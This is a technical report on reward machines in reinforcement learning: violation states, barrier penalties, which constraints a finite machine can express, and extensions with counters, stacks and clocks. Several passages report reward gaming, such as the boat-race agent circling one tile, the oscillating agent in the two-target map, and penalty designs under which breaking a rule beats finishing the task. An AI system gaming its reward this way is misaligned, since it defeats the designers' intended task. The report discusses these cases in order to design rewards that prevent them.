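# Reward machines and violation penalties as a way to encode constraints in reinforcement learning

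## What a reward machine is and how it marks a violation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. A reward machine (RM) is a finite-state machine that produces these rewards. It reads events from the agent's run, such as "coffee collected" or "decoration broken", changes state in response, and outputs a reward that depends on its state. The state is therefore a short record of what has happened so far, which a designer can use to reward a task with several stages or to penalise an agent that has broken a rule.

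A designer can impose a rule on a learning agent by penalizing violations, by counting them in a separate cost signal and setting a limit on it, or by placing a filter between the agent and its environment that removes forbidden actions. Researchers disagree about which approach suits which constraint. Much of the disagreement depends on what the reward machine's states record, when it registers a violation, and what reward it gives at that moment.

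### Why some rewards need a memory

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

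A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of a run is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps later adds 0.729. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The agent has no access to p or r at the start and has to learn from experience.

The reward function in this model is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Earlier events can affect the reward only if the state contains a record of them.

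The office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues shows where a Markovian reward falls short. The agent moves in the four compass directions across a floor plan divided into cells. Some cells have a coffee station, one has the mail, and one is the office, where the agent delivers whatever it carries. Other cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. Suppose that the state is only the agent's position, and that the designer wants to give a reward of 1 for delivering coffee without having broken a decoration. The agent should receive this reward on the step into the office, but that step is the same triple (s, a, s′) whether or not the agent is carrying coffee and whether or not it has broken a decoration. A Markovian reward must therefore be the same in all these cases. If it is 1, an agent that walks to the office empty-handed also receives it, and if it is 0, the agent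 gets no reward for delivering coffee.

One remedy is to add flags to the state by hand, such as "has coffee" and "has broken something". This works, but a good set of flags is hard to find for longer tasks. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove called the general problem a decision process with non-Markovian reward, in which the reward function takes the whole history as its input. For example, an agent should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it beforehand. They proposed that the designer write each desirable or undesirable behaviour as a formula in a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, and attach a numerical reward or penalty to it. An algorithm then labels each state with the relevant part of the past. The result is an ordinary MDP, so standard methods that rely on the Markov property can solve it.

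Whether a reward is Markovian thus depends on what the state contains as well as on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes the reward for delivering requested coffee as non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries.

### The machine and its labelling function

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, where they proposed that designers could write the finite-state machine directly. Learning algorithms usually treat the reward function as a black box, which the agent can query but not inspect. The researchers made their proposal partly because somebody has to program that function anyway, so they saw little reason to hide its structure from the agent. They published a revised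 definition in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022. The reading list for *Reinforcement Learning with Declarative Specifications*, a university course whose page dates from July 2026, gives that version as its main reference on reward machines.

The revised definition starts from a set P of propositions, here called events, each of which is true or false at every step. A simple reward machine over P is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ with these parts:

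- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U, in which the machine stops and the episode ends.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of events that are true at this step, and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ is the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

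The labelling function L determines which events the machine receives as input. Given a state, an action and the next state, L returns the set of events that are true: {c} if the agent has stepped onto a coffee station, {o} for the office, {d} for a decoration, and the empty set for bare floor. A simple reward machine has no other input, so if L misses a broken decoration, the break does not affect the reward.

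In the general definition, δᵣ gives each machine state a reward function, which maps the environment transition (s, a, s′) to a number. This lets a designer reward, for example, speed in one stage of a task and low energy use in the next. The simple machine is a special case in which each reward function looks up the transition's labels and returns the corresponding number. Apart from their terminal states, the simple version is a Mealy machine, with outputs on its transitions, and the general version is a Moore machine, with outputs on its states.

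The 2018 definition has no terminal states, attaches rewards to pairs of machine states, and uses a labelling function that depends only on the environment state. The basic idea is the same, but these differences affect how a machine behaves after a violation.

### Two runs through the office

The reward machine for the coffee task in the 2018 paper has four states. It starts in u₀, where the agent has no coffee yet. Event c moves it to u₁, and from there event o moves it to u₃ with a reward of 1. A broken decoration, event d, moves it from either u₀ or u₁ to u₂. Once the machine is in u₂ or u₃, it stays there. Every transition except the one from u₁ to u₃ gives a reward of 0.

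Suppose the agent's first move takes it onto a coffee station, and the office is three moves further, around a corner. Two routes lead to the cell next to the office. One crosses bare floor, and the other crosses a decoration on the opposite side of the corner.

| Step | Events, compliant run | RM state | Reward | Events, violating run | RM state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {c} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 | {c} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
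| 2 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 | {d} | u₁ → u₂ | 0 |
| 3 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 | none | u₂ → u₂ | 0 |
| 4 | {o} | u₁ → u₃ | 1 | {o} | u₂ → u₂ | 0 |

At step 4 the agent makes the same move from the same cell in both runs, and the labelling function outputs the same event. The reward differs because the machine is in u₁ in one run and in u₂ in the other. Counted from the first step, the compliant run has a return of γ³ and the violating run has a return of 0.

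In the revised machine, breaking a decoration leads to a terminal state, so the violating run ends at step 2 with no reward. The condition on the final edge also changes. The 2018 machine gave a reward of 1 whenever o was true in u₁, regardless of other events, whereas the revised machine also requires d to be false. This makes no difference on the office map, where no cell is both an office and a decoration. If the office cell also contained a decoration, however, the 2018 machine would give full reward to an agent that broke it on arrival. A designer who writes a machine by hand has to decide, for every pair of events that can coincide, which takes precedence.

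### Why the reward becomes Markovian again

The reward in these two runs is non-Markovian if one looks only at the agent's position. It becomes Markovian once the machine's state is part of the picture. The product MDP does this formally: its states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and an RM state. Its transition probabilities follow directly from those of the original environment:

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

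The environment still moves at random, and the machine changes state deterministically in response. The reward for the step is the one the machine assigns in state u to the transition from s to s′, and it is zero once the machine has stopped.

The next machine state and the reward depend only on u and the current transition, because u already records everything in the earlier history that could affect the reward. In the example, "next to the office, in u₁" and "next to the office, in u₂" are now two different states, so a Markovian reward can differ between them. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy for the product MDP has the same expected discounted return in the original environment with the machine attached, and vice versa. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore run on the product.

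Combining the machine's states with the environment's makes the state space larger. An office with 100 cells and a machine with four states make a product of 400 states, although nobody has to build or store them all in advance. The machine's next state can be computed on the fly from the labels the agent reads as it moves, as *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out for a closely related kind of machine.

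But the agent needs access to the machine's state. A policy based only on the floor plan has to act the same way before and after the agent gets the coffee, whereas the agent should first walk to the coffee station and then away from it. If the policy takes the pair ⟨s, u⟩ as input, it needs no other memory. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, prove the corresponding result for machines that also store numerical values. They show that a Markovian policy on the product is enough to act optimally for the non-Markovian goals that the machine encodes.

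### States that mark a violation

The coffee machine enters state u₂ once the agent has broken the specification in a way that no later action can repair. An RM state of this kind is a violation state.

A violation differs from an unfinished task in that nothing the agent does later can repair it. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, describe this difference with terms from runtime monitoring, which checks running programs against a specification. At any point in a run, a specification is in exactly one of four conditions. It is temporarily true or temporarily false if some continuation of the run could change the verdict, and permanently true or permanently false if none could. "Deliver coffee without breaking a decoration" is temporarily false when the agent sets out. It becomes permanently false, which corresponds to the violation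 state, once the agent breaks a vase. The framework lets the designer attach a separate number to each condition, so an agent can receive a small penalty while its task is unfinished and a much larger one after a violation.

Constraints differ in how much of the past the machine has to record. The rule "never stand on a decoration" depends only on where the agent is now, while "never enter the office before collecting coffee" depends on the order of events. The table lists a machine for each rule, where B is the size of the penalty.

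| Constraint | RM state | Events | Next RM state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stand on a decoration | start | no d | start | 0 |
| | start | d | violation | −B |
| | violation | any | violation | 0 |
| Never enter the office before collecting coffee | no coffee yet | neither c nor o | no coffee yet | 0 |
| | no coffee yet | c | coffee collected | 0 |
| | no coffee yet | o without c | violation | −B |
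| | coffee collected | any | coffee collected | 0 |
| | violation | any | violation | 0 |

The decoration rule hardly needs a reward machine if the designer only wants to penalize the agent by B every time it steps on a decoration. The current transition contains all the necessary information, so a machine with a single state is enough. The violation state becomes necessary when a breach should have later consequences, for instance when the agent should lose its reward for the coffee, or when the penalty should apply only to the first breach.

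The office rule needs memory, because entering the office can be a violation at one moment and acceptable ten steps later, even though the agent's position is the same both times. Such constraints are common outside toy examples. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) mentions a home appliance scheduler that must not start the dryer before the washer, and a warehouse robot that must not turn right twice in a row, because that would be a U-turn in a one-way aisle.

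The office machine has the same shape as one that De Giacomo and colleagues draw for Cliff Walking, a textbook exercise in which an agent has to reach a goal along the edge of a cliff. Their formula is "no cliff until the goal", with a value of −100 for falling off and −1 for each step on which the outcome is still open. In their logic, "until" also requires the agent to reach the goal eventually. The office rule does not, so an agent that never moves obeys it. The same runs end in the violation state under both readings, but the readings differ on runs that neither reach the goal nor break the rule.

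### Barrier rewards

In the original coffee machine, an agent that enters the violation state receives no penalty and only loses the chance to earn a reward of 1. A designer who wants a stronger deterrent can put a penalty on the edge that leads into the violation state, as in the table above. In this report, a barrier reward is such a penalty, finite or minus infinity, that is meant to make every violating trajectory worse than some compliant one. A badly chosen value can fail to do this.

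"Barrier reward" is not a standard term. Raman and colleagues use it when they explain that the main idea in handling state constraints with reward machines is "to associate barrier rewards with state sequences that violate the desired specification". Other researchers describe much the same device under other names. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a penalty for visiting states from which the agent can no longer satisfy the safety specification, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls it a "terminal cost".

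These papers also differ in how often they penalize the agent, which matters when comparing the sizes of their penalties. Under the definition above, the agent receives the penalty once, on entry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* makes unsafe states absorbing, so the agent remains there forever and receives −C at every step, for a discounted total of −C/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step is equivalent to a single penalty of 10. Adalat and Belardinelli likewise fix the reward at a constant, zero or negative, for the rest of the run. They intend this to cover both failures that end the episode immediately and hazards after which it continues, such as a self-driving car running a red light and driving on. The agent should not be able to recover a positive return after such an unsafe act.

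The most drastic penalty appears in teaching material, Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2*, which changes the definition of a simple reward machine so that a reward can be any real number or minus infinity. Its example extends the coffee task so that the agent has to bring both coffee and mail to the office, in either order, without stepping on a decoration. The machine has four working states, for an agent that has collected nothing, only the coffee, only the mail, or both. Each of the first three has an outgoing edge labelled ⟨d, −∞⟩. The fourth has an edge labelled ⟨¬o ∧ d, −∞⟩, which penalizes breaking a decoration anywhere but in the office, so the vase in the doorway would again go unpenalized. The only other non-zero reward is 1, for the delivery. Since no finite sum of rewards can offset minus infinity, a run that breaks a decoration ranks below every run that does not.

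The same two lecturers, Alechina and Logan (2025), use a finite penalty in *Reward Machines and Norms*. They discuss a boat race in which the agent earns a reward each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The agent learns to shuttle back and forth over a single tile instead of sailing around the course. Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 for passing the arrows in the proper order, and passing an arrow out of order moves the machine to a sink state with a reward of −1. Like the office rule, this is a constraint on history, and the sink is its violation state.

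Two other techniques have "barrier" in their names but work differently. A control barrier function is a function of the system's state that a controller uses to restrict its choice of actions so that the system stays in a safe region. A logarithmic barrier is a term in an optimisation problem that grows without bound as a solution approaches the edge of the permitted region from the inside, so it takes effect before any violation occurs.

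A barrier reward takes effect only after a violation. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) contains both kinds of mechanism. Its reward penalises entry into a "trap state", which serves as the violation state. The paper acknowledges that this does not stop the agent from violating the specification while it learns, because the agent has to explore the trap state to learn to avoid it.

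## Which rewards and constraints a finite machine can express

A reward machine has no memory besides its current state, and it has finitely many states. However long a run becomes, the machine can sort the possible histories into only a fixed number of groups. Toro Icarte and colleagues state three properties that follow from this:

- A machine with one state can express any Markovian reward function.
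- A machine can express a non-Markovian reward function if the reward depends on the history only through which members of a finite set of regular expressions describe it.
- No machine can express a non-Markovian reward function that separates histories by a property beyond the reach of regular expressions.

A regular expression is a pattern over a sequence of symbols. It combines symbols by putting patterns one after another, allowing a choice between them, or repeating them any number of times. One example is "any steps, then coffee, then any steps, then the office". The set of all sequences that match a regular expression is a regular language.

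### Why regular languages mark the limit

A reward machine can express any Markovian reward function with a single state, because a state can output a whole reward function. That state outputs the Markovian function and returns to itself after every step.

For non-Markovian rewards, the argument rests on an older result that deterministic finite automata (DFAs) recognise every regular language and no others. A DFA reads a sequence of symbols, updates its state after each one, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. A reward machine is essentially a DFA that outputs a reward at each step instead of accepting or rejecting the sequence at the end.

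Suppose a reward depends on which of three regular expressions the history matches. Each expression has an equivalent DFA, and a designer can run all three in parallel and treat their combined state as one RM state. The combined state determines which expressions the history matches, so the machine can give the right reward. The numbers of states multiply, so three automata with four states each can produce a machine with 64 states.

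Conversely, the histories that lead a reward machine to a given state form a regular language, because making that state the only accepting one turns the machine into a DFA for those histories. A machine with n states therefore divides all histories into n regular languages, and its next reward depends on the past only through the language to which the history belongs. This holds for any choice of rewards, since two histories that lead to the same state are interchangeable from then on.

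Regular languages can still express many rewards and constraints. Toro Icarte and colleagues list loops, conditional rules, tasks whose steps the agent can interleave, and safety constraints.

### Counting with and without a limit

A reward machine can count how often the agent has reached a state, but only up to a fixed limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention such counting as an example of what a reward machine cannot express, which is true only when the count has no upper limit. The rule "visit A at most three times" needs one machine state for each count from zero to three, plus a violation state that the machine enters on the fourth visit. A limit of k visits requires k + 2 states, so a machine for a limit of 1,000 has 1,002 states and is easy to generate, though tedious to draw.

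Suppose that several agents share a depot, and that no agent may take out more parcels than it has put in so far. If the number of parcels is unbounded, no finite machine can enforce this rule. Assume that a machine with n states could, and consider n + 1 runs in which an agent puts in 0, 1, 2, ..., n parcels and takes none out. There are more runs than states, so two of them, with i and j parcels put in (i < j), must leave the machine in the same state. If the agent then takes out i + 1 parcels one at a time, the last removal breaks the rule in the run with i parcels but not in the run with j. The machine gives the same reward for that removal in both runs, because it started from the same state and read the same events. It therefore either penalises a compliant run or misses a violation. Adding states only moves the error to longer runs.

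The same argument applies to "Go to A the same number of times as B", an example from *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, 2024), a master's thesis on machines that can count.

A finite machine is enough if the agent's balance is bounded. If the depot holds 20 parcels, the balance lies between 0 and 20, and 22 states are enough, including the violation state. A limit on episode length has the same effect, because an agent that acts for at most H steps can make at most H entries. More generally, episodes of bounded length over a finite set of events have finitely many histories, so a machine with one state per history could express any reward that depends only on those events, though it may be extremely large. In practice, designers often need to know whether a machine of manageable size exists and whether it will still be correct if somebody enlarges the depot.

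If the environment's state includes a display of the agent's balance, the reward machine doesn't have to keep count. The depot rule is then Markovian, and a machine with one state can express it.

### From a formula to a reward machine

A designer can draw a reward machine by hand, infer it from data or compile it from a formula. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues recommend compilation in *LTL and Beyond*. They treat reward machines as a common format for regular expressions and several temporal logics, so that the same learning algorithms work for all of them. A program first translates the formula into a DFA, which becomes a reward machine once its transitions have rewards.

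Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a common choice for tasks that end. It adds a few operators to ordinary propositional logic:

- X φ: there is a next step, and φ holds from there.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step ("always").
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step until then ("until").

With d for a broken decoration, c for coffee and o for the office, the coffee task becomes

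G ¬d ∧ F(c ∧ F o),

or "never d, and eventually c and then o". Since "eventually" includes the present, a single step on which c and o are both true also satisfies the second half. A designer who wants the office to come strictly later would write F(c ∧ X F o).

One can build the automaton by working out, after each step, what the rest of the run must still satisfy. G ¬d requires d to be false now and G ¬d to hold for the rest of the run. F o requires o to be true now or F o to hold for the rest of the run. Substituting the current events into the formula and simplifying gives this remaining formula. Each distinct remaining formula becomes a state of the DFA, and this example has four. The table also shows rewards, with a barrier reward of −B on every edge into the violation state q₃.

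| State | What the rest of the run must satisfy | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | never d, and eventually c and then o | neither c nor d | q₀ | 0 |
| | | c, but neither d nor o | q₁ | 0 |
| | | c and o, but not d | q₂ | 1 |
| | | d | q₃ | −B |
| q₁ | never d, and eventually o | neither o nor d | q₁ | 0 |
| | | o, but not d | q₂ | 1 |
| | | d | q₃ | −B |
| q₂ | never d | no d | q₂ | 0 |
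| | | d | q₃ | −B |
| q₃ | impossible to satisfy | any | q₃ | 0 |

Only q₂ is accepting, because a run that ends there has delivered the coffee and broken nothing. A run that ends in q₀ or q₁ has left part of the task undone. If there is a vase in the office doorway, d and o are true at the same step, and the compiled machine moves to q₃ because G ¬d covers every step, including the last.

The formula does not specify when the agent should be rewarded. In the table, the agent receives 1 on delivery and keeps it even if it breaks a vase on the way out, which makes the formula false. Alechina and Logan avoid this by giving a non-zero reward only on transitions to terminal states, for example 1 if the state is accepting and minus infinity if it is not. In the coffee task, the episode then ends with the delivery, so the table has no rows for q₂.

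### How large the compiled machine can become

This formula needs only four states, but in the worst case the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The two exponentials come from the two steps of the usual translation. The first step produces a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same input. Its states correspond to sets of subformulas, so a formula of length n can require about 2ⁿ of them. The second step produces a deterministic automaton, which has to track every state the nondeterministic one could be in. It needs a state for each such set, so if the nondeterministic automaton has N states, the deterministic one can need up to 2ᴺ.

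Ignoring constant factors, the bound for n = 5 is 2³², or about 4.3 billion states. The product MDP for an office with 100 cells would therefore have up to 430 billion states.

A rule about the end of a run can produce one of these exponentials. Suppose the agent must be at a charging point on the tenth-to-last step of the episode. Because any step could turn out to be that one, a DFA has to record whether the agent was charging on each of the last ten steps, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In the 100-cell office, a learner that stores a separate value for every state and action would then have up to 102,400 product states to cover.

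These figures are upper limits or come from cases designed to be difficult. Camacho and colleagues note that translation tools such as Spot work well in practice despite the doubly exponential bound. The bound mainly means that a short formula does not guarantee a small learning problem.

### Which rules have a moment of violation

A barrier reward penalizes the agent at the step where it breaks a rule. Some rules have no such step, so even a small machine may have nowhere to apply the penalty.

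Camacho and colleagues distinguish safety properties from co-safe properties using prefixes, the initial parts of a run. A safety property requires that a run never has a bad prefix, one that makes the rule permanently false. "Always avoid zombies", from their Minecraft-like example, is a safety property. A co-safe property requires that a run eventually has a good prefix, one that makes the rule permanently true. An example is collecting wood and iron and then using the factory to make a bridge.

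No finite prefix of a run can settle whether an agent satisfies or violates "visit A infinitely often." The agent can still return to A and keep returning after a million steps away, or stop visiting after a million visits. This is a liveness property, meaning that every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. A designer therefore has no edge on which to place the penalty −B correctly. A machine that gave the penalty after a million steps without a visit would be enforcing a deadline, which is a different rule.

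The coffee formula combines the two kinds of requirement. The violation edge in the table enforces "never d". An agent that never fetches coffee but wanders indefinitely does not enter q₃, and it loses only the reward of 1. Penalising this idleness requires a deadline or an end to the episode. "Deliver within 50 steps" is a safety property, because a run that misses the deadline violates it at step 50, but the machine then has to count steps. Under LTLf, the end of the run determines whether each remaining requirement was met, so the machine can penalise unfinished work if one of its events marks the last step.

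An ordinary reward machine can have a violation edge for a rule only if the rule can be checked with finite memory and has a bad prefix, meaning a start of a run that breaks the rule whatever happens next. The depot rule is a safety property because a particular exit breaks it, but no finite machine can recognise that exit in every run. "Visit A infinitely often" needs very little memory, but no step violates it. This classification does not cover rules such as "break a decoration in at most 1% of runs", which limit a policy's behaviour across many runs and cannot be violated by a single run.

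For infinite runs, researchers use automata with a different acceptance condition, such as Büchi automata, which accept a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. The reward then has to encourage repeated visits, since there is no failure to punish. One simple scheme gives a reward of 1 − γ at each visit to an accepting state and applies the discount factor γ only at those visits. Infinitely many visits give a total of (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1, whereas only m visits give 1 − γᵐ. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stops after 100 visits collects about 0.63. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) use a Büchi condition in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* and prove that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1.

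### Adding counters

The only reason a finite machine cannot express the depot rule is that it cannot store a number that grows without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023), the paper that preceded the thesis, adds one or more counters to the machine. Each transition depends on the machine's state, the current events and whether each counter is zero. The transition can add a fixed integer to each counter, but no counter can fall below zero.

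A counter makes the depot rule short. Each entry adds 1 to the counter, and each exit subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero. If the counter is at zero, an exit moves the machine to the violation state with a reward of −B. One working state and one counter are enough for a depot of any size. With two counters, the machine can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of what algorithms can compute.

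Bester and colleagues apply two counters to a harder version of the office task. The agent has to collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee for each recipient and deliver everything. It fails immediately if it breaks a decoration or makes the wrong number of coffees. Their automaton has three non-terminal states, regardless of the amount of mail. An equivalent reward machine needs a state for every combination of task stage and counter values, so it grows with the maximum amount of mail. The researchers had to write complex programs to generate these machines, and this also makes mistakes in the machines harder to find.

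Counters make the machine's diagram smaller, but the agent still has to learn what to do at different counts, because the product MDP includes the counter values as well as the machine's state. Bester and colleagues keep it finite by limiting episodes to H steps, so that no counter can exceed H times the largest increment. With 100 steps, increments of 1 and two counters, there are about 10,000 combinations of counter values for each pair of environment state and machine state, and a standard learning algorithm treats each one as a separate situation.

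### Adding a stack, and an experiment in a maze

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which only the most recent entry is accessible, to a reward machine. At each step, the machine reads the current events and the top symbol on the stack, changes state, gives a reward and replaces the top symbol with a string of symbols, which may be empty. It can express rewards based on deterministic context-free languages, such as those of correctly nested brackets. This makes it more expressive than a machine with one counter and less expressive than a machine with two.

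The paper's main example is an agent that has to find a treasure in a maze and return to the exit by the same route. On the way in, the machine pushes each move onto its stack. On the way back, each move has to be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. Any other move takes the machine to a separate state that serves as a violation state. No finite machine can enforce this constraint on history for routes of every length.

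The designer can also choose how much of the stack the policy takes as input. A full policy conditions on the whole stack, which can take up to about 1.5 trillion values with four directions and a 20-step route. A top-k policy conditions only on the top k symbols, so for k = 1 there are five possibilities, including the empty stack. The top symbol is enough to choose the next move on the way back, but in other tasks a top-k policy may lack information the agent needs. Varricchione and colleagues give a sufficient test: if all situations that agree on the top k symbols have the same value and the same optimal actions in the full problem, a top-k policy can do as well as a full policy. The test requires first solving the full problem with a bound on the stack.

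The researchers compared four agents on mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. Two agents used the pushdown machine with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The other two used a counting reward automaton that stored the route as a number in base 4, with one digit per move. One of these used only Q-learning, and the other also replayed each real step as if the automaton had been in other configurations, a technique called counterfactual experience. The researchers paused training at intervals to run 10 test episodes. The table shows which agents learned to complete the task.

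| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushdown machine, top symbol only | yes | yes | yes |
| Pushdown machine, whole stack | yes | no | no |
| Counting automaton, Q-learning | yes | no | no |
| Counting automaton, counterfactual experience | no | no | no |

The two pushdown agents provide the cleanest comparison, because they shared a machine and an algorithm and differed only in how much of the stack the policy could use. The larger input prevented the agent from learning the task on the two bigger mazes within the available training. The counting agents had a further disadvantage because their automaton can only add constants, so the number of operations needed to update the route number grew exponentially with the route's length. Episodes also ended when they reached a real-time limit, which Varricchione and colleagues think probably cut many of them short. Part of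 the counting agents' failure therefore reflects slow computation rather than a need for more experience. A better encoding might reduce the number of operations but could not avoid the underlying growth, since the researchers show that any counting automaton for a closely related language of mirror-image strings needs exponentially many counter configurations.

The ranking was different on a task that suits counters, in which the agent had to observe a letter A until it turned into a B, and then observe C as many times as it had observed A. The counting agent with counterfactual experience and the pushdown agent with the top symbol did best, though the counting agent's results varied more. Varricchione and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the machines case by case.

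### Variables, measurements and clocks

Machines with counters or stacks still read events that are either true or false. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language for checking running programs, in which events can carry values that the specification can store. A rule can require an agent that has moved north by some distance y to move south by the same y next. After each event, the monitor rewrites the specification into what remains to be satisfied, much as in the LTLf construction, and the agent receives this remainder as part of its state.

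In one of their experiments, the agent reads a number N between 1 and 10 at cell A, visits B and C, and then has to observe D exactly N times. Their agent learned the task for every value tested. Two agents with counting reward automata failed whenever N was above 3, but only because the researchers had defined number events for those automata up to 3. For values that all three could handle, the counting agent that used counterfactual experience learned fastest. Since N stops at 10, an ordinary reward machine with about thirty working states could also express the task, so the experiment shows only that variables make a specification easier to write and extend.

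Donnelly and colleagues also consider a task in which the agent must visit C if it has observed A fewer than M times, and D otherwise. They calculate that counting reward automata need a number of branches that grows with M, because a counter can only be tested for zero. This seems too pessimistic. A transition can set the counter to M − 1 on the first A and subtract 1 on each later A until it reaches zero. After the first A, the counter is zero exactly when the agent has seen at least M of them, so one counter and a fixed number of states suffice. The advantage of variables is clearer for rules that compare or reuse arbitrary values. Their drawback is that the set of possible remainders can be infinite, and tabular learning is then not guaranteed to converge.

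A reward machine can also use numbers that measure the present rather than record the past. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) adds features such as the distance to a target. Its numeric machine gives a reward of −d at distance d, and its "numeric–Boolean" machine gives a small reward r whenever the distance falls and a larger reward R on arrival. An ordinary reward machine can already give a reward of −d, because that reward depends only on the current transition. The new features therefore guide the agent, and they sped up learning in the paper's tests, but they add no memory to the machine.

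This guidance can distort the task. Levina and colleagues consider a map with two targets in opposite corners, where every move brings the agent closer to one of them. An agent that moves back and forth collects r at every step, for a total that approaches r/(1 − γ). The agent prefers the shortest route to a target only if r is less than R(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, r must be below 0.1.

Real-time rules such as "reach the dock within 30 seconds" are awkward for an ordinary reward machine, which would have to divide time into ticks and count them. Signal temporal logic can express such deadlines directly, along with conditions on continuous quantities such as "stay at least one metre from the wall". Bozkurt and colleagues translate its formulas into automata with a clock. Such an automaton can track several obligations at once, each with its own clock reading, and the reward machine stores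 the list of them as its memory. The agent therefore no longer needs the full signal history, which earlier methods for long specifications added to the state. But the length of the list can vary. If every alarm starts its own 30-second deadline, a burst of alarms can add an entry for each one.

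## The case for putting the constraint in the reward

If a reward machine has an edge for the step that breaks a rule, a designer can put a penalty on that edge and leave the rest to the learning algorithm. The agent then has one quantity to maximise, its return, and breaking a decoration changes that return just as other rewarded or penalised events do.

Putting the constraint in the reward means the learning algorithm can stay as it is, since the product MDP is an ordinary MDP. Alechina and Logan also claim that if the machine gives a non-zero reward only when the task ends, any optimal policy satisfies the LTLf specification, provided that it can be satisfied. This holds in a deterministic environment but may not hold in a stochastic one. Suppose that one policy always delivers the coffee at step 12, while another takes a lift that reaches the office at step 2 half the time and otherwise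 gets stuck permanently. With γ = 0.9, the first policy has an expected return of 0.31 and the second 0.45, so the second is optimal even though it leaves the task unfinished in half of all runs.

A reward machine is also easier to read than ordinary reward code, because each rule corresponds to particular edges. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses reward machines for this reason, to write rewards that follow detailed traffic rules. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a foundation model (a large pretrained AI model) writes the machine. A second prompt has a model check whether the machine covers every relevant event, penalises failures enough and avoids rewards that the agent could exploit. A person can read a five-state machine edge by edge, but this is hardly practical for a compiled machine with a thousand states.

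The idea behind this approach is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal can be stated as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If that is true, constraints need no separate treatment. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that these conditions exclude goals that people cannot compare or cannot measure on a common scale. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that a single number can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, but *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this.

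In the office, a penalty of 5 for a broken decoration means one decoration is worth five deliveries. If someone thinks no number of deliveries could justify breaking it, a finite penalty cannot express this view unless the agent has no chance to make enough deliveries to outweigh the penalty.

### Four designs for the violation edge

The designer also has to decide what happens after the violation. The episode can end with no reward, a finite penalty or a reward of minus infinity, or it can continue after the agent receives a penalty.

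Suppose the agent can deliver coffee by a 6-step route that breaks a decoration on step 3, or by a clean 12-step route. Delivery earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Discounted to the start, that reward is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 on the short route and 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 on the clean one. If the agent receives a penalty B on step 3 and the episode continues, the short route returns 0.59 − 0.81B, so the agent breaks the decoration unless B is more than about 0.34. If the violation instead ends the episode with zero reward, the short route returns 0 and the agent takes the clean one.

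If there is no discounting and the agent instead receives a penalty of 0.2 at every step, the clean route returns 1 − 12 × 0.2 = −1.4. An agent that breaks the decoration on step 3 and ends the episode there returns −0.6. The agent therefore does better by breaking the decoration than by finishing the task, and a terminal penalty has to exceed 0.8 to prevent this.

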